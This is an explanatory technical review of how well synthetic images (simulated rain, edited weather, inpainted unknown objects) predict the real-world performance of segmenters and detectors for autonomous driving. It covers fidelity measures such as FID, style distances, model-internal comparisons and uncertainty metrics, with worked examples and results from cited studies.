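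Two of the three earlier rain generators, Cityscapes-Rain and the GAN TPSeNCE, left the segmenters close to their clear-weather scores, so a team that relied on them would have concluded that rain hardly affects segmentation. The third, PBR, which draws physically modelled streaks, lowered scores well below those in real rain. Tijink and colleagues attribute this to its extreme and unrealistic streaks.

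Part of the difference comes from the effects each program includes. Tijink and colleagues built up CascadeRS step by step and found that adding reflections on the road lowered the scores of SegFormer and FastSeg more than adding puddles did. Cityscapes-Rain draws streaks and fog over a dry road, so it leaves out those reflections.

The underlying photographs may also contribute to the wrong error rate. Tijink and colleagues also ran an object detector on the same kinds of images and measured its average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and placing boxes around them accurately. The detector scored 32.2 on clear Cityscapes and 35.6 in the light rain of Cityscapes-Rain. Rain is unlikely to help a detector. It is more likely that the Cityscapes-Rain images show easier scenes, which would make their segmentation scores too high as well.

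The detector results also show how a matching total can hide errors that cancel out:

| Test images | AP, all objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes | 32.2 | 5.9 | 31.0 | 57.3 |
| Real rain (ACDC) | 19.1 | 3.8 | 21.5 | 41.7 |
| CascadeRS, intensity 40 | 27.4 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 52.7 |
| CascadeRS, intensity 60 | 25.3 | 2.5 | 21.4 | 51.6 |
| CascadeRS, intensity 100 | 19.9 | 1.1 | 14.2 | 46.8 |

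At the maximum intensity of synthetic rain, the detector's overall AP is within a point of its AP in real rain. But it does far worse on small and medium objects than it does in real rain, and better on large ones. The AP for small objects matches real rain at an intensity between 30 and 40, and the AP for medium objects at about 60. The AP for large objects doesn't match at any intensity. Tuning the intensity until the overall AP agreed would therefore give an error rate that is too high for distant pedestrians and too low for nearby cars.

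Tuning the images to look right does not lead to the same setting either. Tijink and colleagues measured how closely the images resemble ACDC's rain with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by the features a neural network extracts from them (lower is closer). The distance was lowest, at 99, at intensity 10. At intensity 100, where the detector's overall score agrees best, it was 165, which is further from real rain than the clear photographs were (118).

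ACDC differs from Cityscapes in camera and country as well as rain. Its images also often show drops on the glass in front of the lens, which CascadeRS doesn't draw. If those differences lower the scores on ACDC, the synthetic rain has to be heavier than the real rain to lower scores by the same amount. ACDC doesn't record rain intensity, so nobody can say which synthetic setting should match it.

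### Tying a setting to a measured rainfall

PBR labels its rain intensities in millimetres per hour. The detector's AP in real rain lies between its scores at PBR's 60 and 80 mm/h, rates that would mean a violent downpour. *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues, 2021) describes the weather in its simulated driving scenes only as random. A label in mm/h is more informative, but only if it corresponds to real rain.

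Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, studied this problem on physical test tracks, where nozzles spray water over a real car. The nominal rate is often wrong there too. They cite measurements at CARISSMA, a German facility, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm/h produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. Even a correct rate isn't enough to reproduce rain, because spray tends to contain too many small, slow drops.

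Their method assigns each path through the spray an equivalent natural rainfall:

1. An optical instrument measures the local intensity and counts the drops by size and speed, at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres.
2. For each point on a path, the method looks up natural rain of similar intensity in a library of about 10,000 one-minute samples, recorded over a year in Zhengzhou, China. It scores how closely the drops resemble those in natural rain.
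3. It averages the local intensities R along the path, using these realism scores w as weights: equivalent intensity = Σ wR / Σ w.
4. It computes a standard error for this average, and widens it if the drops are unrealistic or if a lidar's view of a dummy 20 metres away falls outside the range seen in real rain.

For example, if three points have intensities of 8, 10 and 14 mm/h and realism scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the equivalent intensity is 9.7 mm/h, while the plain average is 10.7 mm/h.

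Under a single setting labelled "drizzle", average intensities on the six paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h. Xia and colleagues recommend two of the paths, with equivalent intensities of 11.54 ± 0.31 and 8.28 ± 0.34 mm/h. The ± values give only the uncertainty in the average. Rain along the first path varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm/h. The realism scores of the two paths were only 0.43 and 0.46, and the library has no rain above 20 mm/h, so the method can't yet be used to validate heavier rain.

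Xia and colleagues did not test synthetic images, but their fourth step would also work for them. A tester would need real photographs, each with a rain gauge or visibility reading. The tester could run several segmenters on the photographs taken at, for example, 5 to 10 mm/h, then look for a synthetic setting at which every segmenter gets about the same score for each class as it did on those photographs. If no setting does this, the program is probably missing some effect of real rain. Matching is harder for cameras than for lidar, since camera images also depend on lighting, exposure and background, as Xia and colleagues point out.

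### The same street, real and synthetic

A test may get the overall score right but be wrong on individual images. To check for this, Rosenzweig and colleagues made a synthetic twin of each real image by feeding the 500 Cityscapes validation masks to vid2vid, a GAN that turns a sequence of masks into video. They then ran the segmenter HRNet on each photograph and its twin. Because the two images share a mask, they could compare the scores pair by pair.

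The correlation between the mIoU of a photograph and that of its synthetic twin was 0.403. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 13 of the 50 lowest-scoring photographs would have twins among the 50 lowest-scoring synthetic images, compared with 5 by chance.

Vid2vid works best on continuous video, but the labelled Cityscapes frames jump from scene to scene. Rosenzweig and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 15,000 unlabelled video frames, using a stronger segmenter's output as masks. The correlation rose slightly, to 0.457. But the stronger segmenter was also based on HRNet, so any mistake it shared with the tested network on the real frames would have counted as correct.

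For cars and people separately, the correlation was about 0.7, which Rosenzweig and colleagues call surprisingly strong. By the same bell-curve estimate, nearly half of the worst-scoring tenth of photographs would have twins that also score in the worst tenth. Some of this agreement may have little to do with the quality of the synthetic images. A pedestrian who covers 30 pixels is hard to segment in any picture, and a photograph and its twin have the same pedestrians in the same places. One could check whether the size of the pedestrians in the mask alone predicts the real score as well as the twin does. If so, the synthetic image adds nothing to the prediction.

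They also made images from the masks of 100 random scenes in the CARLA simulator. HRNet's mIoU on these images was 0.196, about 0.07 lower than on the twins. They suggest that some of the simulated scenes may contain situations in which the segmenter fails. But these scenes have no real counterparts, so the drop could equally come from vid2vid generating poor images from simulator masks. In one example, it produced an artefact shaped almost like a stop sign.

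Next, they looked beyond HRNet's scores to its behaviour. For every region it had labelled as one object or surface, they computed 35 measures, such as the region's size and how uncertain the network was along its border. They then trained a discriminator, a program that learns simple rules, to tell from these measures whether the input had been a photograph or a twin. It did this easily for most classes, and on average did even better when it was given only regions that were complete errors. HRNet evidently makes different kinds of mistakes on photographs than on their twins.

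The discriminator's success didn't depend on the gap in IoU, so a class can have nearly the same IoU on real and synthetic images while the segmenter behaves differently on them. But a discriminator will pick up any regular difference, including harmless ones. If the network is always slightly less certain at the edges of synthetic cars, the discriminator can identify the synthetic twins even when every predicted label is the same. Rosenzweig and colleagues accept that a practical test may not need to eliminate these differences in behavior completely.

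Later studies use better generators but mostly make different comparisons. Loiseau and colleagues compare models, and they have no real photographs of the same streets in snow to match their synthetic images. Tijink and colleagues report a score for each image, but their real rain images show different streets from their synthetic ones, so they can compare only the distributions of scores.

ACDC's pairs of clear and bad-weather photographs would allow a direct test. A team could edit the clear photograph into rain or night, run a segmenter on both the edited photograph and the real bad-weather one, and compare the errors on roads, kerbs, poles and buildings. Cars and pedestrians will have moved between the two drives, so comparing errors on them would need staged scenes.

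### Which real measurements would expose the errors

| Error in the synthetic test | How it causes false confidence | How it causes false alarms | Real measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong level or scale | Scores too high for the pass mark | Scores too low for the pass mark | Scores of weak and strong segmenters on labelled real images |
| Wrong severity | Weather lighter than on the road | Weather heavier than on the road | Photographs with a visibility or rainfall reading |
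| Missing or invented effects | No reflections on a wet road | Streaks that no camera would record | Photographs of wet roads after the rain has stopped, and of falling rain |
| Errors on the wrong images | The synthetic twin of a hard scene is easy | The twin of an easy scene is hard | Photographs of the same places in the same conditions |

Real images can also correct a wrong level statistically, if they are a fair sample of the conditions in question.

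False alarms are much easier to find than real failures that the synthetic test misses. Suppose an engineer counts the worst tenth of 500 scenes as failures in both the synthetic and the real images, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.403, as in the experiment with twins. If the engineer checks the 50 synthetic failures against real photographs, 13 are real failures and 37 are false alarms. The other 37 real failures are among the 450 scenes that passed, which the engineer doesn't check. Checking 50 of those at random would find about four.

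## Measuring the gap between synthetic and real images

A developer needs photographs of the same scenes to find the failures that a synthetic test misses, but for snow or floods these seldom exist. A measure of how far the synthetic images are from reality would be an easier way to warn of such failures, and researchers have proposed many. Some compare how the images look. Others run the model under test on a synthetic image and on a photograph of the same scene, then compare the model's internal features, its output, or the parts of the image on which the output depends.

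Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, define several of these measures for single images in the same way. A synthetic image x counts as faithful if at least one real image x′ of the same scene satisfies

D(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where D is a distance between two images, or between the features or outputs they produce, and ε is the largest difference the tester accepts. A tester usually has one or two photographs of a scene out of all those that someone could have taken. The distance to the nearest of them may therefore overstate the true gap but can't understate it. The definition also works in one direction only. Every synthetic image needs a real counterpart, but real scenes need no synthetic one, so a generator that drew the same empty street perfectly every time would pass.

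### FID

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Tijink and colleagues used to compare synthetic and real rain, needs no matching pairs. As *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) explains, a program passes a set of real and a set of synthetic images through Inception, a pretrained image network, and fits a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the features of each set. The distance between the two curves is

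FID = ‖μᵣ − μₛ‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^½).

Here μᵣ and μₛ are the average features of the real and synthetic images. The covariance matrices Σᵣ and Σₛ describe how much the features vary and which of them vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μᵣ − μₛ)² + (σᵣ − σₛ)². If that feature averages 5 on real images with a standard deviation of 2, and 6 on synthetic images with a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

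The FID formula includes neither the masks nor the segmenter. If someone shuffled the masks among the images, every segmenter's mIoU would drop sharply, but the FID would stay the same.

Loiseau and colleagues computed the FID between several kinds of test images and the real images in ACDC:

| Test images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Cityscapes photographs | 184.8 | 188.3 | 194.8 | 236.5 |
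| Standard fog and snow filters | 191.1 | – | 210.7 | – |
| TSIT, a GAN | – | 223.2 | 225.6 | 254.2 |
| Physical fog simulator | 182.8 | – | – | – |
| GenVal with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 163.3 | 177.5 | 164.5 | 180.2 |

Images with a better FID did not always predict real scores better. Stable Diffusion's fog is much closer to real fog by FID than the simulator's, but the simulator's scores followed real scores slightly better across the 40 segmenters (a correlation of 0.82 against 0.77), a difference small enough to be chance. The GAN's results are stronger evidence. Its night images predicted real night scores far better than daytime photographs did (0.83 against 0.39) but have a worse FID, so a team that chose its test images by FID would test night performance on the daytime photographs. In both rain and snow, the GAN's images also predicted real scores better than clear-weather photographs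 did, despite a worse FID.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the lowest FID in all four columns, and in rain, snow and darkness it also predicted real scores slightly better than the GAN did, so FID isn't always wrong. But even the real Cityscapes photographs have values between 185 and 237. Loiseau and colleagues attribute this to the different street layouts in Cityscapes and ACDC, and call it a critical limitation of FID for images with a fixed structure. A generator that reuses Cityscapes masks inherits the same layouts, so part of its FID is unrelated to how realistic its snow looks.

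Other measures of image quality have similar problems. In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving Testing*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) tested 13 of them on simulated driving scenes that two translation models had made more realistic. The measures were not consistent across driving tasks.

### Measuring style alone

If content distorts the comparison, one remedy is to remove it. Yao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Autonomous Driving*, do this with a measure called Style Embedding Distribution Discrepancy (SEDD). They take the output of an early layer of a ResNet, where each of the C channels is a map of how strongly some simple pattern, such as an edge or a texture, appears at each position. For every pair of channels i and j they compute

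Gᵢⱼ = Σ Fᵢ(h, w) · Fⱼ(h, w),

summing over all positions (h, w). The result, called a Gram matrix, records which patterns tend to occur together but not where. Cutting the feature maps into tiles and rearranging them would leave it unchanged.

A small network then condenses the matrix into 64 numbers. Yao and colleagues trained it to place all real datasets close together and each synthetic dataset apart from them. The first version of SEDD is the straight-line distance between the average of a new dataset and the average of the real ones. The second, the maximum mean discrepancy, also takes the spread into account. With a function k that is large when two images have similar style numbers, it is

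SEDD₂ = mean k(real, real) + mean k(synthetic, synthetic) − 2 · mean k(real, synthetic).

| Images | SEDD₁ | SEDD₂ |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI (real) | 0.103 | 0.085 |
| Cityscapes (real) | 0.122 | 0.111 |
| nuScenes (real) | 0.143 | 0.197 |
| CARLA, translated to look like Cityscapes | 0.135 | 0.170 |
| CARLA, translated to look like KITTI | 0.172 | 0.158 |
| CARLA, untouched | 0.193 | 0.307 |
| SHIFT | 0.210 | 0.275 |
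| Virtual KITTI 2 | 0.275 | 0.406 |
| Virtual KITTI | 0.316 | 0.494 |

The measure rates Virtual KITTI 2 as closer to real images than the older Virtual KITTI, which shows the same streets, and a person would too. NIMA, an ordinary image-quality score, does worse. It rates both virtual datasets above the real KITTI, presumably because it gives clean pictures higher scores.

But the table also puts the CARLA images in Cityscapes style closer to reality than the photographs in nuScenes. Yao and colleagues defined "real" using only KITTI and Cityscapes, so SEDD probably measures likeness to those two datasets. The two versions also rank the CARLA translations differently. Yao and colleagues removed the night scenes by hand, which excludes the condition where a synthetic test has most to offer, and they warn that the method may fail in extreme lighting. They didn't compare SEDD with any segmenter's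 scores, so it isn't known whether a lower value means a better test.

### Asking models whether an image looks real

People can usually recognise an unrealistic picture of snow without a formula, and vision-language models can now imitate that judgement cheaply. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* used a jury of three such models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers edited 40 clear-weather photographs from ACDC to show fog, rain, snow and night. Each model compared the original and edited versions side by side and accepted the edit only if the weather was convincing and the rest of the scene was unchanged.

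The jury accepted the best edited snow slightly more often than real snow (0.925 against 0.917), but the difference is a single verdict, 111 acceptances out of 120 against 110 out of 120. The comparison is also not quite like for like, because the judges saw each real photograph on its own and had to decide only whether the weather was convincing. Some of the real snow may have been light, as the researchers point out, and this could favour an editor that exaggerates the weather.

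Gemini accepted 99% of the real images but only 44% of the edited ones, while the other two judges accepted 72% and 76% of the edited ones. Gemini may detect traces of editing that the others miss. The researchers did not have people check the verdicts, and they advise using the acceptance rates to rank editing methods, not as absolute measures of quality.

They also measured each edited image's distance from real bad-weather images in the feature space of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Both methods ranked generative editors above simple filters, but they ranked different editors first. OpenAI's images were closest to the real ones in CLIP's features but came third with the jury. The disagreement was extreme at night, when the jury accepted 96% of the edits from Gemini and Qwen, yet every editing method's images were at least 65 times as far from the reference images as real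 night photographs were. Overall brightness and colour may dominate CLIP's features at night, in which case the distance is a poor measure of whether headlights and street lamps look right.

The reasons for rejection matter more to a test of segmentation than the rejection rates, because an image whose content has changed may no longer match its mask. When the jury rejected an image from imgaug, a library of simple filters, it was almost always because the image looked artificial. About two thirds of the rejections for Qwen, the jury's favourite, were purely because the edit had changed the content of the scene.

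### Features inside the model

All these measures give the same value whichever segmenter is under test. Cheng and colleagues argue that such measures can't be enough. Even if a synthetic image is almost identical to the photograph, pixel by pixel, the segmenter's outputs for the two are guaranteed to match only if it is robust to changes of that size. Networks often lack this robustness. In an adversarial example, a change too small for a person to see alters the output.

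One can instead compare what happens inside the model. The tester runs it on both images of a pair, records the features f^l at certain layers l, and requires

D(f^l(x), f^l(x′)) ≤ ε

at each of them. A common choice for D is the cosine distance, 1 − u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 0 when two lists of features u and v have the same proportions. FID uses features too, but they come from Inception, which may respond to things the segmenter ignores.

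This measure is weak because it treats all the features alike. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features and the label "person" at some pixel depends on three of them. The distance is tiny if only those three change, even though the pixel loses its "person" label, and large if only the other 997 change, even though the label stays the same. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fidelity*, give this as the reason for looking only at what influences the output.

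### Outputs

At the next level, the tester compares the model's outputs on the two images. For segmentation, D could be 1 minus the IoU between the two predictions. This comparison needs no mask and is stricter than comparing two scores. Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels, and the segmenter misses 20 pixels of leg in the photograph and 20 pixels of head in the synthetic image. Both predictions have an IoU of 0.80 with the mask, so the scores match. But the predictions share 60 of the 100 pixels they cover together, so their IoU with each other is 0.60.

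A synthetic image can be faithful in this sense even if the segmenter gets it wrong, as long as the segmenter makes the same mistake on the matching photograph. But the measure also counts differences that wouldn't matter to any driver, such as those in the outline of a pedestrian 200 metres away.

Cheng and colleagues therefore propose safety-aware fidelity, which ignores errors that could not cause harm. The tester first decides which objects in the scene matter for safety. The model's outputs for the synthetic image and the photograph match if it perceives those objects in the same way in both. The outputs still match if the model detects a distant car only in the photograph, but not if the car is just ahead.

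To try this out, they took 90 KITTI photographs and made three synthetic versions of each. One imitated the look of CARLA, and the other two came from ControlNets, one given the photograph's edges and the other its depth map. They ran three object detectors on all the images and counted the large objects that a detector missed only in the photograph (false confidence) or only in the synthetic image (a false alarm).

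They then varied the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images by up to 20% and recorded the smallest and largest total of such disagreements:

| Detector | CARLA style | ControlNet, edges | ControlNet, depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105 to 123 | 216 to 231 | 230 to 240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215 to 244 | 475 to 512 | 592 to 610 |
| SSD300 | 105 to 130 | 107 to 117 | 240 to 256 |

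The images that imitated a simulator did best or nearly tied for best with every detector, and those made from depth maps did worst. Tuning the filters made less difference than choosing the generator. The number of disagreements fell by 3% to 19% between the worst and best settings.

The best setting also depended on the detector. For images in CARLA style, FCOS agreed best with the photographs when contrast and brightness were both raised by 20%, and SSD300 when both were lowered. For SSD300, the best setting changed again when small objects were included. A generator tuned with one model may therefore need retuning for another.

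The totals count false confidence and false alarms together, although false confidence is worse. Cheng and colleagues judged whether an object mattered by its size in the image, a method they call oversimplified. A child at the kerb can appear smaller than a distant lorry. For segmentation, a tester could instead use the measured distance and check whether the segmenter labels most of the body "person" in both images for each pedestrian within braking range.

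The experiment used the same 90 images for tuning and for measuring the result, so the improvement might be smaller on new scenes. Cheng and colleagues state that the method assumes a generator that is faithful on matched pairs will also be faithful on scenes nobody has photographed, and they left testing this assumption to later work. When they had DALL-E 3 draw scenes from written descriptions, they could not control the number and position of the cars well enough to compare individual objects, so they compared the share of nearby objects that a detector missed instead.

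### The evidence behind an output

Even matching outputs may have different causes. Safaei and colleagues give the example of a car that steers left in both the synthetic and the real image, once because of a pedestrian and once because of a road sign. If the car passes the synthetic test because of the sign, the result may not carry over to a real scene without the sign. They call agreement between the causes "mechanism parity".

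Their larger study is a preprint, submitted to a journal and not yet peer-reviewed. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, find the parts of an image that matter by looking for a small change that would alter the output:

1. They reduce the model's output to one number s, for example the average probability that a pixel is drivable road, and choose a target 0.1 away from it.
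2. Starting from the image x, an optimiser changes the pixels step by step to make the following sum small: (s(x̂) − target)² + w · mean|x̂ − x| + λ · TV(x̂). Here x̂ is the changed image. The second term keeps the changes small, and the third, the total variation, discourages speckle.
3. Of all the steps that achieve at least 80% of the intended shift, they keep the one with the smallest change.
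4. The size of the change at each pixel, averaged over the three colours, is the decisive map.
5. They average the maps of the photograph and the synthetic image over a grid of 16 by 16 cells. The mean squared difference between the two grids is the distance in evidence.

A second version averages the map within each class, such as road or pole, to show which kinds of object have gained or lost influence. Computing one map takes about a second on a graphics card.

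The researchers used 96 KITTI photographs whose scenes also exist in Virtual KITTI 2. Ten ControlNets, trained in different ways, each generated an image of every scene from the virtual scene's label map. The three fixed models were a network that predicts the steering angle and the two parts of the driving network YOLOP that segment the drivable area and the lane lines. The combinations of scene, generator and model gave 2,880 cases. In 426 of them (14.8%), the synthetic image ranked high for appearance and output but also for the difference in evidence.

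If the two rankings were unrelated, about 13.5% of the cases, or 389, would still fall into this group. The actual count of 426 therefore shows that appearance and output barely predict the evidence as this method measures it. It does not indicate a special kind of failure.

The rankings are also relative, so a generated image could rank high and still differ considerably from the photograph. For the drivable area, the IoU between the predictions on the photograph and on the generated image averaged only about 0.45. For lane lines, a case that the researchers use to illustrate high fidelity had an agreement score of 0.20 out of 1. The measure of appearance compared each generated image with the Virtual KITTI rendering, not with the photograph. An engineer is likely to have mistaken the generated image for a faithful copy in few of the 426 cases.

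The correlations support the same conclusion as the count. If matching outputs implied matching evidence, output agreement would have a strong negative correlation with evidence distance. On the 96 pairs, the correlation was +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines. On 60 further pairs from two scenes absent from the generators' training data, the values were −0.07, −0.05 and −0.02, none distinguishable from zero. Neither the cosine distance between the models' internal features nor LPIPS, which compares two images patch by patch using a network's features, was much more informative.

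### Signal or noise

A correlation near zero could mean that the decisive map captures something the other measures miss, or that it is mostly noise. Safaei and colleagues tested this by training two copies of the steering network on images with a small patch in one corner. The patch's brightness indicated the correct steering angle for the first copy but was uninformative for the second, which still had to rely on the road. On 60 new images, the two copies agreed equally well with the original network, but the first copy's decisive maps were 3.5 times as concentrated on the patch as chance would predict. Its distance in evidence from the original was also about twice that of the second copy. The method can therefore detect a model that gives correct outputs for the wrong reason, at least when the reason is as obvious as this patch.

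They could not make the same control work for the two segmentation tasks, which matter more here. They also recomputed the maps with a simpler method, based on how strongly each pixel affects the output. The distances from the two methods agreed well for the drivable area, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but the correlation was only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. So the method passed its control for steering, but the steering maps depend heavily on how one computes them. The drivable-area maps are stable, but nobody has shown that they find a planted cause. The lane-line maps are not stable, and nobody has shown that they find a planted cause either.

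Training the generators to reduce the mismatch did not work. Of the ten generators, one plain generator learned only to reproduce its target images. The other nine were also penalized, three for differences in output, three for differences in the decisive maps and three for differences between the class averages. None of the nine had a significantly smaller distance in evidence than the plain generator. The three trained for the steering network produced visibly broken images, with about three times the plain generator's pixel error.

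This contradicts the team's 2025 paper, which reported that such training helped. In that paper, a small network adjusted only the generator's settings, such as prompt strength, using a larger set of pairs. The new study retrained the ControlNets themselves and evaluated them differently, so the researchers can't tell which change caused the different result. With 96 pairs, they could also have missed a modest improvement.

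The study uses only KITTI and its virtual copy, and its main results come from just three scenes. The two segmentation tasks are much simpler than labelling 19 classes. Because s is an average over the whole image, the map shows what would change the total amount of drivable road, and a pedestrian who covers 100 pixels hardly affects that total. A test for pedestrians would require computing s over the pedestrian's own pixels. The researchers suggest using the method to pick scenes for a closer look, and warn that a small distance does not guarantee that a synthetic test is safe to rely on.

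The method also fits poorly with the tests developers most want to run. It needs a photograph of the same scene in the same conditions, and that photograph usually doesn't exist when a tester turns a clear street into a foggy one. For such cases, the 2025 paper suggests checking whether the decisive map stays stable as the simulated conditions change. But a segmenter may well rely on different parts of the street in real fog, where only the nearest kerb and the rear lights of the car ahead are visible. A stable map could therefore be a sign that the synthetic fog is too weak.

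## Unknown objects and the model's stated confidence

When a segmenter labels a sofa on the road "car", the planning software can still slow the vehicle if the segmenter reports low confidence. To test the stated confidence with synthetic images, a tester can paint unknown objects into street photographs and check whether confidence drops there, or generate images of bad weather and check whether confidence still matches how often the labels are right.

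### How a segmenter signals doubt

The numbers that softmax turns into class probabilities p are called logits. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes:

H = −Σ p · ln p.

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and with 19 classes it can't exceed ln 19, or about 2.94. High entropy indicates low confidence. The maximum logit, the largest class score before softmax, is an even simpler measure, but for this one it is a low value that indicates low confidence.

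The two measures can disagree. Suppose a model has three classes, and its logits are 6, 2 and 1 at a pixel on a car but 2, −2 and −3 at a pixel on a sofa. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same at both pixels, so each gets a top probability of 98% and an entropy of 0.13. The maximum logit is 6 on the car and 2 on the sofa, so only the maximum logit can serve as a warning. Loiseau and colleagues used both measures, and cite earlier work in which the maximum logit detected unknown objects better.

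To turn doubt into an alarm, the tester picks a threshold and flags every pixel beyond it. Suppose a tiny picture has 20 sofa pixels and 100 street pixels with these entropies:

| Entropy | Sofa pixels | Street pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of street pixels that the alarm flags when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the unknown-object pixels. Here the alarm has to catch 19 sofa pixels, so the threshold is 1.0. At that threshold, it also flags 10 of the 100 street pixels, so the FPR95 is 10%.

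AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random sofa pixel has higher entropy than a random street pixel. Fifteen sofa pixels have higher entropy than all 100 street pixels, four have higher entropy than 90 of them, and the last has higher entropy than none. The sofa pixel therefore has the higher entropy in 1,860 of 2,000 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

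In a Cityscapes image of two million pixels, an FPR95 of 10% means that about 200,000 pixels are wrongly flagged as unknown, perhaps a hundred times the size of the unknown object. Papers therefore usually add average precision (AP), which measures the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, averaged over all thresholds. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) warns that scoring only the road area hides false alarms in the rest of the image.

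### Painting unknown objects into Cityscapes

Some older benchmarks pasted cut-out objects onto street photographs. As the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out, the unknown objects in Fishyscapes, an early benchmark, are synthetic, while those in RoadAnomaly21 were part of the original photograph. GenVal paints its objects with a diffusion model instead, which can adapt them to the light and the ground around them. Loiseau and colleagues made each image as follows:

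1. They drew a square box at a random place in the bottom three quarters of a Cityscapes photograph. Its side was a random length between a quarter and half of the image height, or 256 to 512 pixels at full resolution.
2. They cut out the box with a margin around it, 1.5 times as wide and high in all, and resized it to 512 by 512 pixels.
3. They filled the inner box with noise, left the margin clean, and had Stable Diffusion denoise the box to match a prompt that named the object.
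4. They outlined the object with Grounded Segment Anything.
5. They put the picture and the mask back into the photograph and smoothed the join with the last round of noising and denoising described earlier.

Running this automatically for 42 kinds of object produced 23,040 images. The researchers picked 656 of them by eye, leaving out pictures with clashing colours or with only part of an object, such as an animal's head.

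They then ran their 40 segmenters on these images and on RoadAnomaly21, the set of 100 web photographs, whose objects are similar in size to the painted ones. Across the segmenters, entropy on the painted objects correlated at 0.94 with entropy on the real ones, whether they used the 656 images or all 23,040. The 95% interval, calculated by the method used earlier for weather, is 0.89 to 0.97 if the 40 segmenters are independent, and 0.82 to 0.98 if they count as only 15 independent ones.

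This is less impressive than it sounds, because some segmenters have high entropy on everything, including real objects, painted objects and ordinary walls. AUROC, FPR95 and AP measure how well uncertainty separates an object from the street, which is what detection requires. The correlation for these metrics was around 0.8 on the 656 chosen images, with either measure of uncertainty, and somewhat lower on the full set. At 0.8, the synthetic test would put about four in five pairs of segmenters in the right order.

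The gain from choosing images by hand is probably real, since the researchers judged how the images looked and not how well the scores matched. It is less clear that realism explains the gain, because rejecting failed images also removes some in which Grounded Segment Anything may have outlined the wrong object.

### When the background causes the alarm

The web photographs in RoadAnomaly21 don't look like Cityscapes, and Loiseau and colleagues note that this alone causes weak models to make errors in the background of the image. A model can therefore score poorly on RoadAnomaly21 because it misses the unknown object or because it flags parts of the ordinary street as unknown. The street in GenVal images always comes from Cityscapes, so the second kind of error hardly appears there.

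de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, measured the background's effect with a similar painting method called POC. They painted the same 25 kinds of object into photographs from Cityscapes, the Indian Driving Dataset and ACDC. With Mask2Anomaly, a detector trained to flag unknown objects, FPR95 rose from 0.5% on Cityscapes to 1.0% on Indian streets and 6.2% in ACDC's bad weather. With RPL, another such detector, it rose from 0.7% to 1.8% and 2.6%. The detectors gave the painted objects high scores everywhere. What changed was the street, where for example a night sky could look almost as suspicious as the object.

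de Jorge and colleagues conclude that a test of unknown objects should have no change of scenery at all, since vehicles will drive in areas that their training data represents well. That is sensible for finding out which fault is to blame. But a car that drives at night will meet unknown objects at night, and a detector that floods the planner with alarms about the sky is of little use there, however well it scores by day.

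### Artefacts, odd places and a zoo

If inpainting leaves traces in an object's texture or along its edge, a segmenter could score well by reacting to those traces rather than to the unfamiliar object itself. To check this, Loiseau and colleagues inpainted cars, which the segmenters were trained to recognize, into the same scenes. The segmenters responded to inpainted cars much as they did to real cars, and very differently from how they responded to inpainted unknown objects.

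This is good evidence that artefacts don't explain the result for these 40 segmenters. The generator probably draws cars best, though, so repeating the control with painted cyclists would strengthen the evidence. The control also provides little evidence about detectors trained on pasted objects, which may have learned to recognise signs of pasting. POC builds the control into its test by also painting known objects such as cars and people, so a detector that flags everything synthetic scores lower.

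The two teams disagree about the final smoothing step. In an example from Loiseau and colleagues, it removes a visible edge around the box. de Jorge and colleagues tried a similar step and asked people to compare the results. In 71% of cases it made no significant difference, in 25% it added artefacts that made the picture clearly less realistic, and in only 4% did people prefer it. They blend the two pictures instead:

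new pixel = (1 − m) · original pixel + m · painted pixel,

where m is the object's mask with a softened edge. Away from the object m is 0, so lane markings and other details stay exactly as they were in the photograph. The mask also remains valid, because nothing redraws the object afterwards.

GenVal's random boxes can put a refrigerator on a house front, or make a vase at the far end of the street as tall as a bus. A segmenter's low confidence may then come from the object's position or size rather than its unfamiliarity. POC first finds the road and places the box inside it. When de Jorge and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures, they preferred the guided placement in 43% of cases and the random one in 18%, with no clear preference in the rest. The researchers point out that the road fills much of the image, so a random box often lands in a reasonable spot. GenVal's boxes are also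 at least a quarter of the image height, so it doesn't test for small debris far ahead, which a fast car most needs to detect early.

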